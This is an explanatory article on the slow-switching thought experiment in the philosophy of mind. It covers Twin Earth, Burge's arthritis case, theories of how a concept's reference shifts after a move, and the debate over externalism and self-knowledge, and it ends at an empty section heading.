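# Slow switching: when a concept's reference changes with the surroundings and its owner does not notice

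## Twin Earth and the traveler who does not know of the move

Slow switching is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind. Someone carries a sleeping traveler from Earth to a planet where everything looks the same, but the liquid in the rivers and taps is a different chemical compound. The traveler wakes, suspects nothing, stays for years and goes on using the word "water". According to a theory many philosophers hold, the word and the concept behind it slowly come to refer to the local liquid, and the traveler never notices. Tyler Burge and Paul Boghossian popularized the case in the late 1980s. Philosophers have used it to ask what people know about their own present thoughts, and what happens to memory and reasoning when a concept changes without its owner noticing.

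The theory is externalism, the view that the content of some thoughts depends partly on the thinker's physical or social surroundings. The content of a thought is what the person is thinking about and what they think about it, for example that water is wet. Externalism conflicts with the natural assumption that what a person thinks depends only on what goes on inside that person. Descartes apparently assumed this when he claimed to know his own thoughts while suspending judgment about everything else. The argument against this assumption begins with a story older than the traveler's, in which nobody travels.

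### Two liquids, one word

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that matches Earth in nearly every way, down to the English its people speak. The liquid they call "water" is a different compound from H2O, with a long chemical formula that Putnam shortened to XYZ. Philosophers often call it twin water. It tastes like water, quenches thirst, fills the lakes and falls as rain. Putnam set the story in 1750, before chemists on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Oscar, an ordinary English speaker on Earth, has a double on Twin Earth with the same appearance, feelings and interior monologue. (Human bodies consist largely of water, so the two men could not literally match. Philosophers agree to overlook this, and Putnam's parallel example of aluminum and molybdenum pots and pans avoids the problem.) Oscar nevertheless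 uses "water" to refer to H2O, while Twin Oscar uses it to refer to XYZ.

According to Putnam, the word "water" applied to the same liquid in 1750 as in 1850, although chemists knew more by then. They had not narrowed a word that once covered both liquids. He bases this on how people explain such a word. A speaker who points at a glass and says "this is water" applies the word to whatever is the same liquid as the stuff that she and her neighbors have mostly called "water". Whether another sample is the same liquid is a scientific question, which may take a long time to answer. An Earth speaker of 1750 who called XYZ "water" would therefore have made a mistake, though no one alive could have pointed it out.

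So far the twins differ only in what they refer to, and an opponent of externalism can grant that without alarm. To get from reference to content, Putnam needs a further premise, that content fixes reference: if two words apply to different things, they cannot have the same content. (The reverse does not hold. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may apply to exactly the same animals and still differ in meaning.) With that premise the argument runs as follows:

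1. In 1750 Oscar's "water" applies to H2O, and Twin Oscar's "water" applies to XYZ.
2. If two words apply to different things, they differ in meaning.
3. So Oscar and Twin Oscar mean different things by "water".
4. Yet the two men are alike in every internal respect.
5. So what a person means by a word depends partly on something outside that person.

The University of Notre Dame's *The case for externalism* (2004), a set of lecture notes, gives a longer version of this argument and treats the link between meaning and reference as its key premise. One apparent counterexample is the word "I", which seems to mean the same thing whoever says it but refers to a different person for each speaker. Perhaps "water" works in a similar way and means something like "the clear drinkable liquid around here", in which case the twins would share a meaning after all.

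The notes give a counterexample to the proposal that "water" means the drinkable liquid around here. A woman from Earth steps out of a spaceship on Twin Earth, looks at a lake and says "There's lots of water around here." The proposal would make her right, but she seems to be wrong, because the lake holds none of the stuff she is talking about. The example works against this proposal but not against every similar one. Suppose "water" means the clear drinkable liquid common in the region where the speaker learned the word. Then her remark is false, as it should be. But her word would still refer to H2O after fifty years on Twin Earth, so anyone who believes in slow switching has to reject this version.

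Putnam drew his conclusion about the meanings of words. Colin McGinn and Burge soon extended it to thoughts, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* quotes Burge as saying that the twins "are in no sense duplicates in their thoughts". One strong argument for the extension is that a person who sincerely says "water is wet" expresses a belief with the content of that sentence, so if the twins' sentences differ in content, their beliefs do too. The Notre Dame notes also give an argument that does not rely on the premise about meaning and reference. Two beliefs with the same content cannot differ in truth while the facts stay the same. If both twins look at the same glass of XYZ and form the belief they would express with "that's water", Oscar's belief is false and Twin Oscar's is true, so their beliefs differ in content.

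### A patient with arthritis in his thigh

While Putnam varied the stuff in the surroundings, Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, varied only how other people use a word. His example is a patient with many ordinary beliefs about arthritis. The man correctly thinks that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that stiff joints are a symptom. He also thinks that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, but he accepts the correction and asks what else might be wrong with his leg.

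Burge then asks the reader to imagine the same man in a different community. Up to the moment he speaks to the doctor, his bodily history, his pains and the words he has heard and spoken are all the same. But in this community, "arthritis" also covers various other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh, according to doctors, dictionaries and informed laymen.

Burge argues that the man in the imagined community does not believe that he has arthritis in his thigh, because he has had no way to pick up the concept of arthritis. The word he has learned stands for a broader class of ailments, which philosophers have nicknamed "tharthritis". His belief that he has tharthritis in his thigh is true, whereas in the original story he has a false belief about arthritis. Nothing inside him differs between the two stories, so the difference in content comes from the people around him.

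Most people could not define most of the diseases, metals and trees they talk about, yet they have beliefs about them. This counts against the objection that a man who thinks arthritis can lodge in a thigh does not understand the word, and so has no beliefs about arthritis for Burge to work with. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* attributes the wide acceptance of Burge's view to the fact that people can think about things without knowing everything about their nature, which an opponent seems to have to deny. The patient's own behavior also supports Burge, because he takes himself to have been wrong about arthritis and does not tell the doctor that he was using the word in a private sense.

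Burge's version also covers a traveler who moves between communities on Earth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) uses Peter Ludlow's example of "chicory" and "endive", words that British and American English swap. The two salad greens look alike to an untrained eye. An American and a Briton could be the same inside in every relevant way and still think about different plants when each says "chicory".

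### The traveler

In the stories so far, the thoughts of two people (or of one person in two possible lives) differ in content at a single time. In slow switching, the content of one person's thoughts changes over the course of one life. Suppose someone moves Oscar to Twin Earth one night while he sleeps. He wakes in what looks like his own bed and goes about his usual business, unaware that he has been moved.

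On the first morning he points at a glass on the table and thinks "that's water". The glass holds XYZ, but his concept still refers to H2O because one night's journey has not changed it, so his thought is false. He is in the same position as the visitor by the lake, except that she knew she had traveled.

Over the following years, Oscar drinks XYZ, washes in it and talks about it with people whose word "water" has never referred to anything else. Externalists commonly hold that at some point his own word and concept come to refer to XYZ as well. They disagree about when this happens, and about whether his old concept survives alongside the new one. If the change is complete, Oscar is now right when he points at a glass of XYZ and says "that's water".

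On the first morning, Oscar falsely believed that the glass held water. Years later he correctly believes that it holds twin water, though he has no separate word for twin water and has never heard of XYZ. He uses the same words as before, but they now express a new belief with a different content. People usually replace a false belief with a true one because they find something out, but no one has corrected Oscar, and he has learned nothing about the liquid that bears on the question.

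Burge, quoted in lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame, says that such a person "would have no signs of the differences in his thoughts". The arthritis case works the same way. If a speaker unknowingly moves from a community where "arthritis" covers only the joints to one where it also covers the thigh, and stays long enough to become a member, the speaker will come to mean tharthritis by the word and may never notice. By contrast, the patient in the doctor's office is told that he was wrong and can say afterwards what he used to believe.

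### Two claims that seem to collide

Externalism is in tension with a second claim, that people have armchair knowledge of what they are thinking. Most people accept this claim before they have done any philosophy. Armchair knowledge is gained by reflection or introspection, without investigating the surroundings. A person has to touch water to find out whether it is wet, but she seems able to tell by reflection alone whether she is thinking that water is wet.

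The two claims are in tension, though they do not contradict each other outright. If the content of Oscar's thought depends on which liquid surrounds him, then knowing the content seems to require knowing something about the liquid, which he can learn only by investigation. After a slow switch, Oscar cannot tell by reflection alone whether the thought he expresses with "water" is about water or twin water. One might conclude that he does not know by reflection what he is thinking. And if he doesn't, people who have never traveled may not know this way either, since they have no more evidence than he has.

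Incompatibilists hold that externalism and armchair knowledge of one's own thoughts cannot both be true. Compatibilists hold that externalism leaves such knowledge intact. Much of their dispute over slow switching concerns the step from "he cannot tell the two thoughts apart" to "he does not know which one he has", a step that Burge rejects. (In a separate argument, Michael McKinsey charges that externalism and armchair self-knowledge together would give people armchair knowledge of facts about the outside world.)

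In discussing McKinsey's argument, Alex Byrne separates privileged access to one's thoughts, which means being better placed than anyone else to know them, from peculiar access, which means having a way of knowing them that no one else has. Oscar, the traveler, risks losing peculiar access. If he had to work out his own thoughts from evidence about his behavior and surroundings, he would no longer have a special way of knowing them, but he might still have privileged access, because he is always there to observe himself and his neighbors are not.

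Both claims are hard to give up. The thought experiments support externalism, and it more or less follows from several leading theories of how thoughts get their content, including those on which a concept has its content because of causal relations to things in the world. Rejecting externalism would mean rejecting those theories too. As for armchair knowledge, it is very hard to believe that anyone needs a chemical analysis of the tap water before she can know what she is thinking about. Another set of notes from the University of Notre Dame calls it "just obvious" that people know their own thoughts in a way they cannot know other people's.

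Not everyone finds it so obvious. Pierre Jacob, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, considers externalism more plausible than anything philosophers believe about introspection, and thinks it is backwards to test externalism against those beliefs. Psychologists have also found that people are often mistaken about their own minds, but much of that research concerns why people choose or judge as they do. A shopper can be wrong about why she picked a pair of stockings and still know that she is thinking about stockings.

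Other philosophers reject externalism. John Searle, for example, would let "water" apply to anything with the familiar everyday properties. On his view, Oscar was right on the first morning and no switch ever took place. Others accept externalism about ordinary content but add a "narrow" content that depends only on what is inside the thinker. David Chalmers describes this narrow content as a function from surroundings to ordinary content. On this account, a slow switch changes Oscar's surroundings and therefore his ordinary content, but the function stays the same, and Oscar can perhaps know it without investigating his surroundings.

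## How a concept comes to refer to something new after a move

Oscar never decides to use the word "water" differently, and nobody teaches him a new definition. Externalists who believe in slow switching therefore have to say what in his surroundings changes what his concept refers to, and how much of it is enough.

### Contact with samples and deference to speakers

Boghossian (1989), in *Content and Self-Knowledge*, describes two relations that help to determine what a person is thinking about. Someone has the concept of water partly because H2O is the liquid her "water" thoughts typically concern. She has the concept of arthritis partly because she lives among people who use the word in a certain way, and she defers to them. Oscar's move changes both relations. Gibbons (1996), in *Externalism and Knowledge of Content*, says that the traveler needs enough causal contact with both XYZ and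 people who use "water" to refer to it before he acquires the concept of twin water.

Either contact with the surroundings or deference to other speakers may be enough on its own to determine what a concept refers to. In *The Vagaries of Reference*, Michaelson (2022) imagines a hermit, Olop, who lives in Madagascar and wakes up one day in its exact counterpart on Twin Earth. Olop never notices and spends the rest of a solitary life there, calling the place "Madagascar". Although Olop has no one to defer to, the usual verdict is that after quite some time Olop will be talking about Twin Madagascar. In Burge's arthritis case, by contrast, only the community's use of the word differs.

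Contact with samples alone cannot determine what a concept refers to, because samples have too many features in common. Farkas (2003), in *Does Twin Earth Rest on a Mistake?*, compares two people who learn the word "crack", one from cracks less than half a centimeter deep and the other from deeper ones. It would be odd to conclude that they have different concepts, since neither cares about the depth. Farkas uses the example against the kind of externalism that rests on Twin Earth stories. She argues that a difference between samples affects the concept only if it matters to the thinker, in which case it will show up inside the thinker. An externalist can reply that speakers care whether something is the same liquid as their samples long before they know what makes it the same liquid. Oscar and his twin share that concern, but their concepts refer to different liquids because their samples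 differ.

A speaker's intention to keep using a word as before also complicates deference. Sainsbury (2025), in *"Adequate Ideas" and Proper Names*, describes the use of a name as a practice that people sustain by intending to use the name as the others do. A newcomer can join simply by hearing the name and repeating it, meaning whatever the others mean. If Oscar intended only to use "water" as his neighbors do, he would presumably join the Twin Earth practice on his first day, as soon as he asked one of them whether the water was hot. But he does not think of himself as a newcomer, and he also intends to use the word as he always has. These two intentions never conflicted on Earth, but they do on Twin Earth, where his neighbors use the word for a different liquid.

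### Evans and the dominant source

On one well-known account of reference, Oscar's word should never change its reference. The American philosopher Saul Kripke suggested that someone introduces a word such as "gold" by pointing at samples. Ball (2007) explains in *Twin-Earth Externalism and Concept Possession* that the word then refers to the substance that makes up all or almost all of those samples, and that later speakers refer to the same substance because a chain of speakers links them to that first naming. Oscar's chain will still lead back to Earth after he has spent fifty years on Twin Earth.

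Gareth Evans, a British philosopher, argued in 1973 that a name can come to refer to something new even though the chain of speakers passing it on is never broken. "Madagascar" once referred to part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood a report and passed the name on as the name of an island, without meaning to change anything. People who use the name today are talking about the island, but they would still be talking about the mainland if the first naming settled what the name refers to.

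Evans thought that Kripke had put the causal link in the wrong place. *Evans*, a set of University of Washington lecture notes on his paper, quotes his view that the link runs from the "states and doings" of a thing to "the speaker's body of information". On his view, a name refers to the dominant source of the information that speakers associate with it, which may differ from whatever the information fits best. This matters in Oscar's case because nearly everything he believes about water, such as that it is wet, quenches thirst and falls as rain, fits both liquids equally well. These beliefs cannot show which liquid he has in mind, but their origins might.

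Evans also described a case in which a name may come to refer to someone new. A youth nicknamed Turnip leaves his town, and fifty years later a different man settles nearby as a hermit. The town's elders mistake him for Turnip and call him that. Younger residents learn the name from them, and in time the elders die. If the elders passed on hardly anything about the youth, most of what people now associate with "Turnip" comes from the hermit, and the name has become his. If they passed on many stories about the youth, the name still refers to him, and the residents would admit on learning the facts that the hermit is not Turnip.

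Oscar's case differs from Evans's story in a way that affects the result. In the story, the name comes to refer to someone else only after everyone in the town who knew the youth has died. Oscar learned his word from H2O and still remembers Earth, but he now lives among people who learned theirs from XYZ, so the change in reference has to happen within one person.

### Ten years in numbers

Suppose that Oscar's knowledge of what he calls "water" consists of separate items, such as a memory of a flooded cellar or the belief that the kitchen tap drips. The figures here are invented. He arrives with 1,000 items that come from H2O. He picks up one item from XYZ on his first day and 120 in total during each full year, and he forgets nothing. The table shows the share of his information that comes from XYZ under three ways of counting.

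| Time on Twin Earth | Items from H2O | Items from XYZ | XYZ share, all items equal | XYZ share, Earth items count double | XYZ share, Twin Earth items count triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.3% |
| Year 1 | 1,000 | 120 | 11% | 6% | 26% |
| Year 10 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 55% | 38% | 78% |

On day 1 H2O is the dominant source however the items are counted, which fits the verdict that Oscar is wrong when he points at a glass of XYZ and thinks "that's water". H2O is still dominant after a year. By year 10 the dominant source depends on how the items are weighted. If all items count equally, XYZ becomes dominant after eight years and four months. One could count the Earth items double because they include the lessons from which he learned the word, and then the change takes sixteen years and eight months. If one instead counts the Twin Earth items triple, to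 favor what he has recently seen and touched, it takes about two years and nine months.

The idea of a dominant source gives no reason to prefer one set of weights, or to set the threshold at half. If dominance required two thirds of the information, counting every item equally would also give sixteen years and eight months. The counting is doubtful too. Oscar learned on Earth that water puts out fires, and he has seen XYZ do it many times since. It isn't clear whether that is one item or several, or which liquid it comes from.

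Michaelson makes this kind of complaint about Michael Devitt, who defended Kripke's approach by holding that later events, as well as the first naming, help determine what a name refers to. According to Devitt, each use of a name in the presence of its bearer strengthens the link between them. Uses that arise from thoughts about something else count against that link, and enough of them shift the reference. Michaelson calls this a voting scheme and points out that it doesn't determine when the reference shifts unless someone specifies how heavily to discount older uses and how much extra weight to give to perception. He makes the same criticism of Evans.

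Real cases are also hard to date. Burgess (2014), in *Madagascar revisited*, argues that the reference of "Madagascar" shifted decisively in the sixteenth century, not the seventeenth. A change can take place without a sharp date, just as a man can go bald although no single hair makes the difference. But an externalist who accepts Evans's account has to allow that for a stretch of Oscar's life, possibly several years, the question "which liquid does he mean?" has no clear answer.

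Michaelson proposes that a name's reference can depend partly on what happens after someone uses it. Louis Armstrong's improvised vocals on one record became the first scat singing because a musical style grew out of them. Similarly, a mistaken use of a name may turn out to have started a new practice if people go on using the name for the new thing. Oscar's first "that's water" on Twin Earth might then be the beginning of a new use if he stays, but a slip if someone takes him home the next night. This is hard to reconcile with the usual verdict that his first remark is false. Michaelson prefers to say that a single remark can belong to both the old practice and the new one. We can then say what the speaker refers to relative to either practice, but it is hard to say what he refers to without specifying a practice until the old one has died out or he has lost his attachment to it.

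### Specimens that set the standard

Jane Heal, a philosopher at Cambridge, gives a different account of what has to change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching*, she holds that certain specimens serve as the standard for a word like "water", and that the word applies to other things if they resemble those specimens in the right way. The practice works only because people remember particular specimens and can usually recognize them when they meet them again. A slow switch is the replacement of one set of specimens by another. After Oscar has been on Twin Earth for a while, the river by his new house and the tap in his new kitchen have the role that a river and a tap on Earth used to have.

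This account improves on a count of information in one respect, because it gives some items a special role. A thousand casual facts about water may matter less than the few samples Oscar would appeal to if asked what he meant. But the account does not give an exact date for the switch either. Heal imagines asking the traveler what he means in the first few days. He would mention what he had a bath in last week, what is in this glass, what he skated on last winter and what comes out of that tap. Some of these samples are H2O and some are XYZ. Heal asks, "Under what conditions, then, is a switch complete?"

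Heal (1998) thinks the switch is probably never complete. She argues that, once we understand how words for natural kinds work, we should expect the traveler to confuse two kinds of stuff, rather than expect his memories to take on new content. Her account of specimens suggests why. Oscar remembers the pond he skated on as a boy, and that pond remains one of his standards for what counts as water after he gets to know a new river. Oscar and Olop the hermit would both be in this position for as long as their memories of the old place last. Someone who forgot every particular encounter with water on Earth, and kept only general beliefs about it, would be a better candidate for a complete switch.

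### What the traveler ends up with

Philosophers have described four possible results. Which one occurs affects what Oscar can remember of his old thoughts and whether he can reason with old and new beliefs together.

On the replacement view, the concept of twin water takes the place of the concept of water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the default interpretation of the story and lists Ludlow and Anthony Brueckner among its adherents. Ludlow argues that Oscar now stands in a new network of causal and social relations, so his earlier contents "must surely fade out of the picture" (quoted and criticized in Kraay 2002, *Externalism, Memory, and Self-Knowledge*). The replacement view is also simpler. Oscar has one word, one set of beliefs to go with it and one set of habits, so giving him two concepts may seem excessive.

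On the addition view, he keeps the concept of water and also acquires the concept of twin water. Burge, who calls this "cohabitation", said in 1998 that it "was always the assumed case". His 1988 paper on switching described a person who definitely thinks one thought on some occasions and definitely thinks its twin on others. It did not discuss replacement, largely because Burge found replacement clearly implausible. Boghossian noticed both readings in 1989. He adopted replacement, to follow tradition and keep matters simple, but called addition "perfectly coherent" and "a lot more interesting".

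The main argument for addition is that nothing in the story seems able to take a concept away. Gibbons observes that it is easy to see how contact with a new substance could give someone a new concept, but not how it could remove an old one. If Oscar swam in the ocean as a child and now recalls how salty the water was, it seems fairly clear to Gibbons that he is thinking about H2O. Oscar doesn't need new contact with H2O to keep thinking about it. Ball argues that a person can have a concept of a natural kind without ever encountering it. In one of his examples, which comes from Burge, the inhabitants of a planet without water have the illusion that a clear liquid flows in their rivers. Their chemists theorize that the liquid is H2O, and they seem to have the concept of water. If people can acquire the concept without contact, it is hard to see why Oscar should lose it for lack of contact.

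A defender of replacement can answer that Oscar's case differs from that of a woman who moves from Norway to the Sahara and keeps her concept of snow. She finds nothing new in the desert to call "snow", whereas Oscar applies the word "water" to XYZ every day on Twin Earth. This makes it more plausible that his old use of the word fades, but it does not show that he loses the old concept.

Addition raises a difficulty that replacement avoids, which Boghossian states in a note. Suppose the traveler has both concepts and thinks something he would express as "I have arthritis". What makes this thought involve one concept rather than the other? It cannot be where he is when he thinks it, because then one night's journey would have been enough to change his thoughts. It also cannot be the words, the feelings or the role in his reasoning, because these are the same for both concepts. Boghossian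 is asking what determines which thought the traveler has, and that question would remain even if we set aside how he could know which one it is.

Gibbons answers with a story about two cousins. You have a cousin called Vinnie on your mother's side and another on your father's. They look alike, and you have never realized that there are two. At dinner with your mother's family, talk of a wedding reminds you of her side's Vinnie dancing there, and you say, "Vinnie sure can dance." Later, with your father's family, talk of a party reminds you of the other Vinnie dancing, and you say the same words. Gibbons thinks that you referred to a different man each time because a different memory led you to speak, even though the two beliefs play the same part in your thinking. By the same reasoning, Oscar's "water" thoughts would be about H2O when they come from memories of his childhood on Earth, and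 about XYZ when they come from the glass in his hand.

This works well for thoughts with a single origin, but many thoughts have several. If you believe that Vinnie is a lawyer because you saw one cousin carrying a briefcase and heard the other complain about a judge, it may be impossible to say which cousin the belief is about. Oscar's belief that water is good for houseplants is similar, because it comes from thirty years of watering them on one planet and ten on the other.

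One proposal is that such thoughts involve a single concept that covers both liquids. Farkas discusses a man who cannot tell small shadows from small cracks and has no interest in doing so. She says he has one concept, "crackdow", a word she takes from Gabriel Segal. She denies that it means "shadow or crack". Similarly, the concept of a horse does not mean "stallion, mare or gelding", even though every horse is one of these. On her view, the man has this concept whichever of the two he meets, so no move could change it. An externalist could say instead that Oscar's concept covered only H2O at first and widened after the move. Kraay reports that Sven Bernecker briefly considers the possibility that a concept covers both liquids for some time immediately after a switch.

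The mixed concept fits Oscar's behavior, since he applies "water" to both liquids without hesitation. It fits his intentions less well, because he takes himself to be talking about one kind of stuff and would regard it as a discovery that his samples were of two kinds. Speakers who make such a discovery sometimes let the word cover both kinds, as happened with "jade", which applies to two different minerals, and sometimes decide that the word never applied to one of them. Until Oscar makes the discovery, his use of "water" does not settle which response would be right.

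That is a reason to prefer the fourth possibility, that it is indeterminate which liquid he refers to. Gibbons suggests applying Hartry Field's theory of expressions that refer partly to one thing and partly to another. On this theory, a sentence is true if it is true whichever of the two things the word is taken to refer to. "Water is wet" is true either way. "There is water in this glass", said of a glass of XYZ, is true if "water" refers to XYZ and false if it refers to H2O, so it is neither determinately true nor determinately false. If his concept were mixed, the same remark would simply be true. Indeterminacy seems the natural description of the middle years in the table, whatever the right description of the later ones.

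Kraay thinks the evidence does not decide between replacement and addition. In his view, Burge's claim that memory keeps old contents and Ludlow's claim that they fade are both empirical, and neither man offers scientific evidence. Richardson, in *Slow Switching And The Psychology Of Memory*, likewise complains that the debate has overlooked scientific work on memory. Such work could show how people store and update what they know, but it could not by itself settle which liquid a stored belief is about, since the twins' brains could store their beliefs in exactly the same way. Kraay prefers addition because replacement would deprive Oscar of some of his memories.

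### A sentence about gin

Very few externalists have said how to choose between these interpretations. Heal tests them on a sentence that mentions both periods of Oscar's life. Long after the move he says: "Water is all I drink now, but years ago I drank water with gin." One argument starts from the present:

1. The first "water" refers to XYZ, because Oscar is talking about what he drinks now.
2. The second "water" has the same content as the first.
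3. So the second "water" refers to XYZ as well.

On this reading the second half of his sentence is false, as there was no XYZ in his gin. But it is just as easy to start from the past:

1. The second "water" refers to H2O, because Oscar is expressing a memory of what he drank on Earth.
2. The first "water" has the same content as the second.
3. So the first "water" refers to H2O as well.

Now the first half is false, because he no longer drinks any H2O. Neither argument obviously takes priority, and Heal thinks the second may give the better interpretation for some purposes. Both arguments depend on the word keeping one content throughout the sentence. Someone who accepts the addition view can reject that assumption and take the first "water" to refer to XYZ and the second to H2O. Then everything Oscar says is true, but his words are ambiguous in a way he cannot detect.

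In 2005 the philosopher Sanford Goldberg proposed tentative rules for interpreting the traveler, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes. By default, an interpreter should take Oscar's words to refer to things in his present surroundings. This default can fail if he has only just arrived, if his reasons for a belief make sense only when the belief concerns his earlier surroundings, or if he means to report from memory a particular event that took place on Earth. Goldberg is not sure that either of the last two conditions is enough on its own to override the default. But he thinks either one is sufficient if Oscar, on hearing about the switch, would also disavow the interpretation that fits Twin Earth.

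The rules seem to make each half of the sentence about gin refer to a different liquid. The default applies to the first half, which is about what Oscar drinks now. In the second half he is reporting something that happened on Earth, and he may well mean the stuff he used to mix with gin, which was H2O whatever his word "water" now stands for. If he were told about the switch, he would probably protest that he had not been claiming to have drunk XYZ on Earth. Similarly, Evans said the townspeople might agree, on learning the facts, that the hermit was not Turnip.

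On a rival principle, the interpreter chooses the reading that makes as many of Oscar's beliefs true as possible, giving more weight to the more important ones. Jackman (2015), in *Externalism, metasemantic contextualism, and self-knowledge*, defends a principle of interpretation that leads to a weighted total of this kind. If the word must have one content throughout, Oscar's memories of Earth support H2O and his daily dealings support XYZ, so the result depends on the weights, as it did with the dominant source.

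Goldberg's rules need no such total, but they rely on judgments that are no easier to make. To apply the exception for new arrivals, an interpreter has to know how long a traveler counts as having just arrived. To apply the test of disavowal, the interpreter also has to judge what Oscar would say after learning that there are two liquids, a distinction he had never drawn when he spoke. He might reply that he had meant the same stuff in both halves of the sentence, and that he had been wrong to think there was only one. That reply would leave open which liquid he meant, and it is close to Heal's description of him as someone who has confused the two.

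## Why a judgment about one's present thought stays true after a switch

Oscar can make a self-ascription, a judgment about his own thought, such as "I am thinking that water is wet". Burge argued in a 1988 paper, *Individualism and Self-Knowledge*, that this judgment is true on either planet, however long Oscar has been there. If Burge is right, a slow switch can change what Oscar's word "water" refers to, and so what he is thinking, without making him wrong about what he is thinking.

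### The thought inside the judgment

Burge starts from Descartes, who held that he could not be mistaken in judging that he was thinking. He extends the point to fuller judgments. One of his examples, which the lecture notes *Burge on ‘basic self-knowledge’* (2004) quote, is "I think (with this very thought) that writing requires concentration". Burge calls such judgments self-verifying, because making one is enough to make it true. "Thinking" here means only having the thought in mind, whether or not one believes it. Applied to Oscar, the argument has five steps:

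1. To judge "I am thinking that water is wet", Oscar has to think that water is wet, because that thought is part of the judgment.
2. His surroundings, past or present, help to fix the content of that thought.
3. The judgment contains no second thought about water, whose content his surroundings could fix differently.
4. So if the inner thought is about H2O, the judgment ascribes to him a thought about H2O, and if it is about XYZ, the judgment ascribes to him a thought about XYZ.
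5. Oscar has the thought in the act of making the judgment, so the judgment is true.

The table applies this to "there is water in this glass", a thought that can itself be false, on the assumption that the switch is eventually complete. Philosophers call a thought about the world first-order and a thought about a thought second-order.

| Where Oscar is | First-order content | True of the glass? | Self-ascription | True of Oscar? |
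|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, before the move | There is water in this glass | Yes | I am thinking that there is water in this glass | Yes |
| Twin Earth, first morning | There is water in this glass | No | I am thinking that there is water in this glass | Yes |
| Twin Earth, after the switch | There is twin water in this glass | Yes | I am thinking that there is twin water in this glass | Yes |

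On the first morning, Oscar is wrong about what is in the glass but right about what he is thinking. His self-ascription would be false only if it ascribed a thought about water while he was having one about twin water, or the reverse. The argument also applies during the years when it may be indeterminate which liquid he refers to. If "water" refers to H2O, he is both having a thought about H2O and ascribing one to himself, and the same holds for XYZ. On Field's theory, his self-ascription is then true, even though his remark about the glass is not determinately true.

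Some critics have questioned the phrase "with this very thought". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Status of Self-Verifying Judgments*, T. Parent points out that self-reference ties a judgment only to itself, not to the first-order thought. But Burge's argument works without the phrase. Nobody can write the sentence "I am thinking that water is wet" without writing the words "water is wet". If the judgment likewise contains the first-order thought, nobody can make the judgment without having the thought.

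### Knowing a thought without knowing what makes it possible

Burge claims that Oscar knows what he is thinking, which is more than being right about it. Burge argues that Oscar can know this even though he doesn't know the local liquid's chemistry, which might seem to prevent it. He compares this to perception. Someone can see that there is a cup on the table without knowing anything about light or the retina, though she could not see the cup without them. Oscar may need a history of contact with H2O to think about water, but he doesn't need to know about that history to know what he is thinking. According to Burge, Descartes made the opposite error. He could think about his own thoughts without thinking of physical objects, and wrongly concluded that the thoughts did not depend on such objects.

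In *Content and Self-Knowledge*, Boghossian accepts part of this. A coin is round because of how the molecules at its edge are arranged, but people can see its shape without knowing that. He objects, however, that nobody can detect a thing's relation to something else by inspecting the thing alone. He imagines a currency whose coins all look the same and are made of the same metal, but are worth five or ten cents depending on which mint they came from. People could not tell such a coin's value by looking at it, however closely. If the content of a thought depends on relations to the surroundings, Oscar likewise could not tell what his thoughts were about by looking inward.

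According to Burge, Oscar's thought is part of his judgment about it, so he cannot pick out the wrong thought by mistake. On this view, Oscar is not inspecting anything. A coin exists whether or not anyone makes a judgment about it, so a person can mistake one coin for another, and other people can examine it too. Boghossian compares Oscar's kind of knowledge to "I am here now", which is true and justified as soon as anyone thinks it. On his first morning on Twin Earth, Oscar could think "I am here now" and be right, although he would name the wrong planet if asked where he was.

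Boghossian doubts that people know their own thoughts without evidence. If they did, he would not expect them to know more by paying attention, or adults to report their inner states better than children. He would also not expect people to make mistakes about their own minds, but they do. Kraay considers this criticism misguided because Burge can say that only a narrow class of judgments is immune to error.

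### Fears, standing beliefs and thoughts just past

This class of judgments is narrow and excludes much of what people know about their own minds. Someone can judge "I believe that writing requires concentration" without having the belief. She may tell her students that it does, yet happily write with the television on. Judgments about what one wants or fears can be false in the same way. Boghossian explains in a note to *Content and Self-Knowledge* that a person can produce a thought by thinking about it, but cannot produce a sudden want or a fright by judging that she has one.

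The judgment must also occur at the same time as the thought. "I just now thought that writing requires concentration" can be false even if the thought occurred a fraction of a second ago. Boghossian regards this case as central to self-knowledge, since people ordinarily have a thought first and then know which thought it was.

If Oscar judges "I fear that the water is running out", he may be wrong that he fears it or wrong about what he fears. Only the second kind of error is relevant to slow switching, since moving to Twin Earth doesn't turn hopes into fears. Bernecker objected in 1996 that Burge explains how someone knows what she believes, but not how she knows that she believes it rather than, say, doubts it. This is a gap in Burge's account, but philosophers who reject externalism have to explain the same thing.

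Burge's 1988 argument does not rule out errors about the content of a mental state that is not part of the judgment itself. Suppose the addition view is correct, and Oscar still has a belief, formed on Earth, that the water at his grandmother's house tasted of iron. That belief is about H2O. If he now ascribed it to himself using his concept of twin water, he would be wrong about its content. His judgment would still match the thought it contains, but neither would match the belief he was trying to report.

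Burge has conceded that judgments like these are limited in scope. Kraay quotes him as saying in 1996 that they make up "a significant segment of our everyday mental activity", and in 1998 that they are "just a small sub-class" of what people know about their own minds with special authority. Both remarks can be true, because people might make such judgments often and still know much more about themselves in other ways. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the central aim of Burge's early work was only to show that externalism is compatible with authoritative self-knowledge. A single genuine case would be enough to show this, and Boghossian agrees that it would count against his own position.

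Kraay accepts that Burge's theory is consistent but argues that it explains little. A person could go through life without ever making a self-verifying judgment. Nobody can find out by introspection how common these judgments are, because looking for them produces more of them. Burge calls them paradigm cases of self-knowledge, but Kraay complains that almost no one has explained what that means. Bernecker later defended the theory by giving up privileged access to one's attitudes, which he called one of the "Cartesian superstitions". Kraay compares this to becoming a skeptic because one argument against skepticism has failed.

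Kraay's complaint counts against Burge's argument as a general theory of self-knowledge, but it does not restore the conflict between externalism and armchair knowledge. Being unable to explain how Oscar knows his fears does not show that externalism prevents him from knowing them. Still, compatibilists usually want to defend more than a few judgments about one's present thought, and they need another account for the rest.

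### A belief that takes its content from its cause

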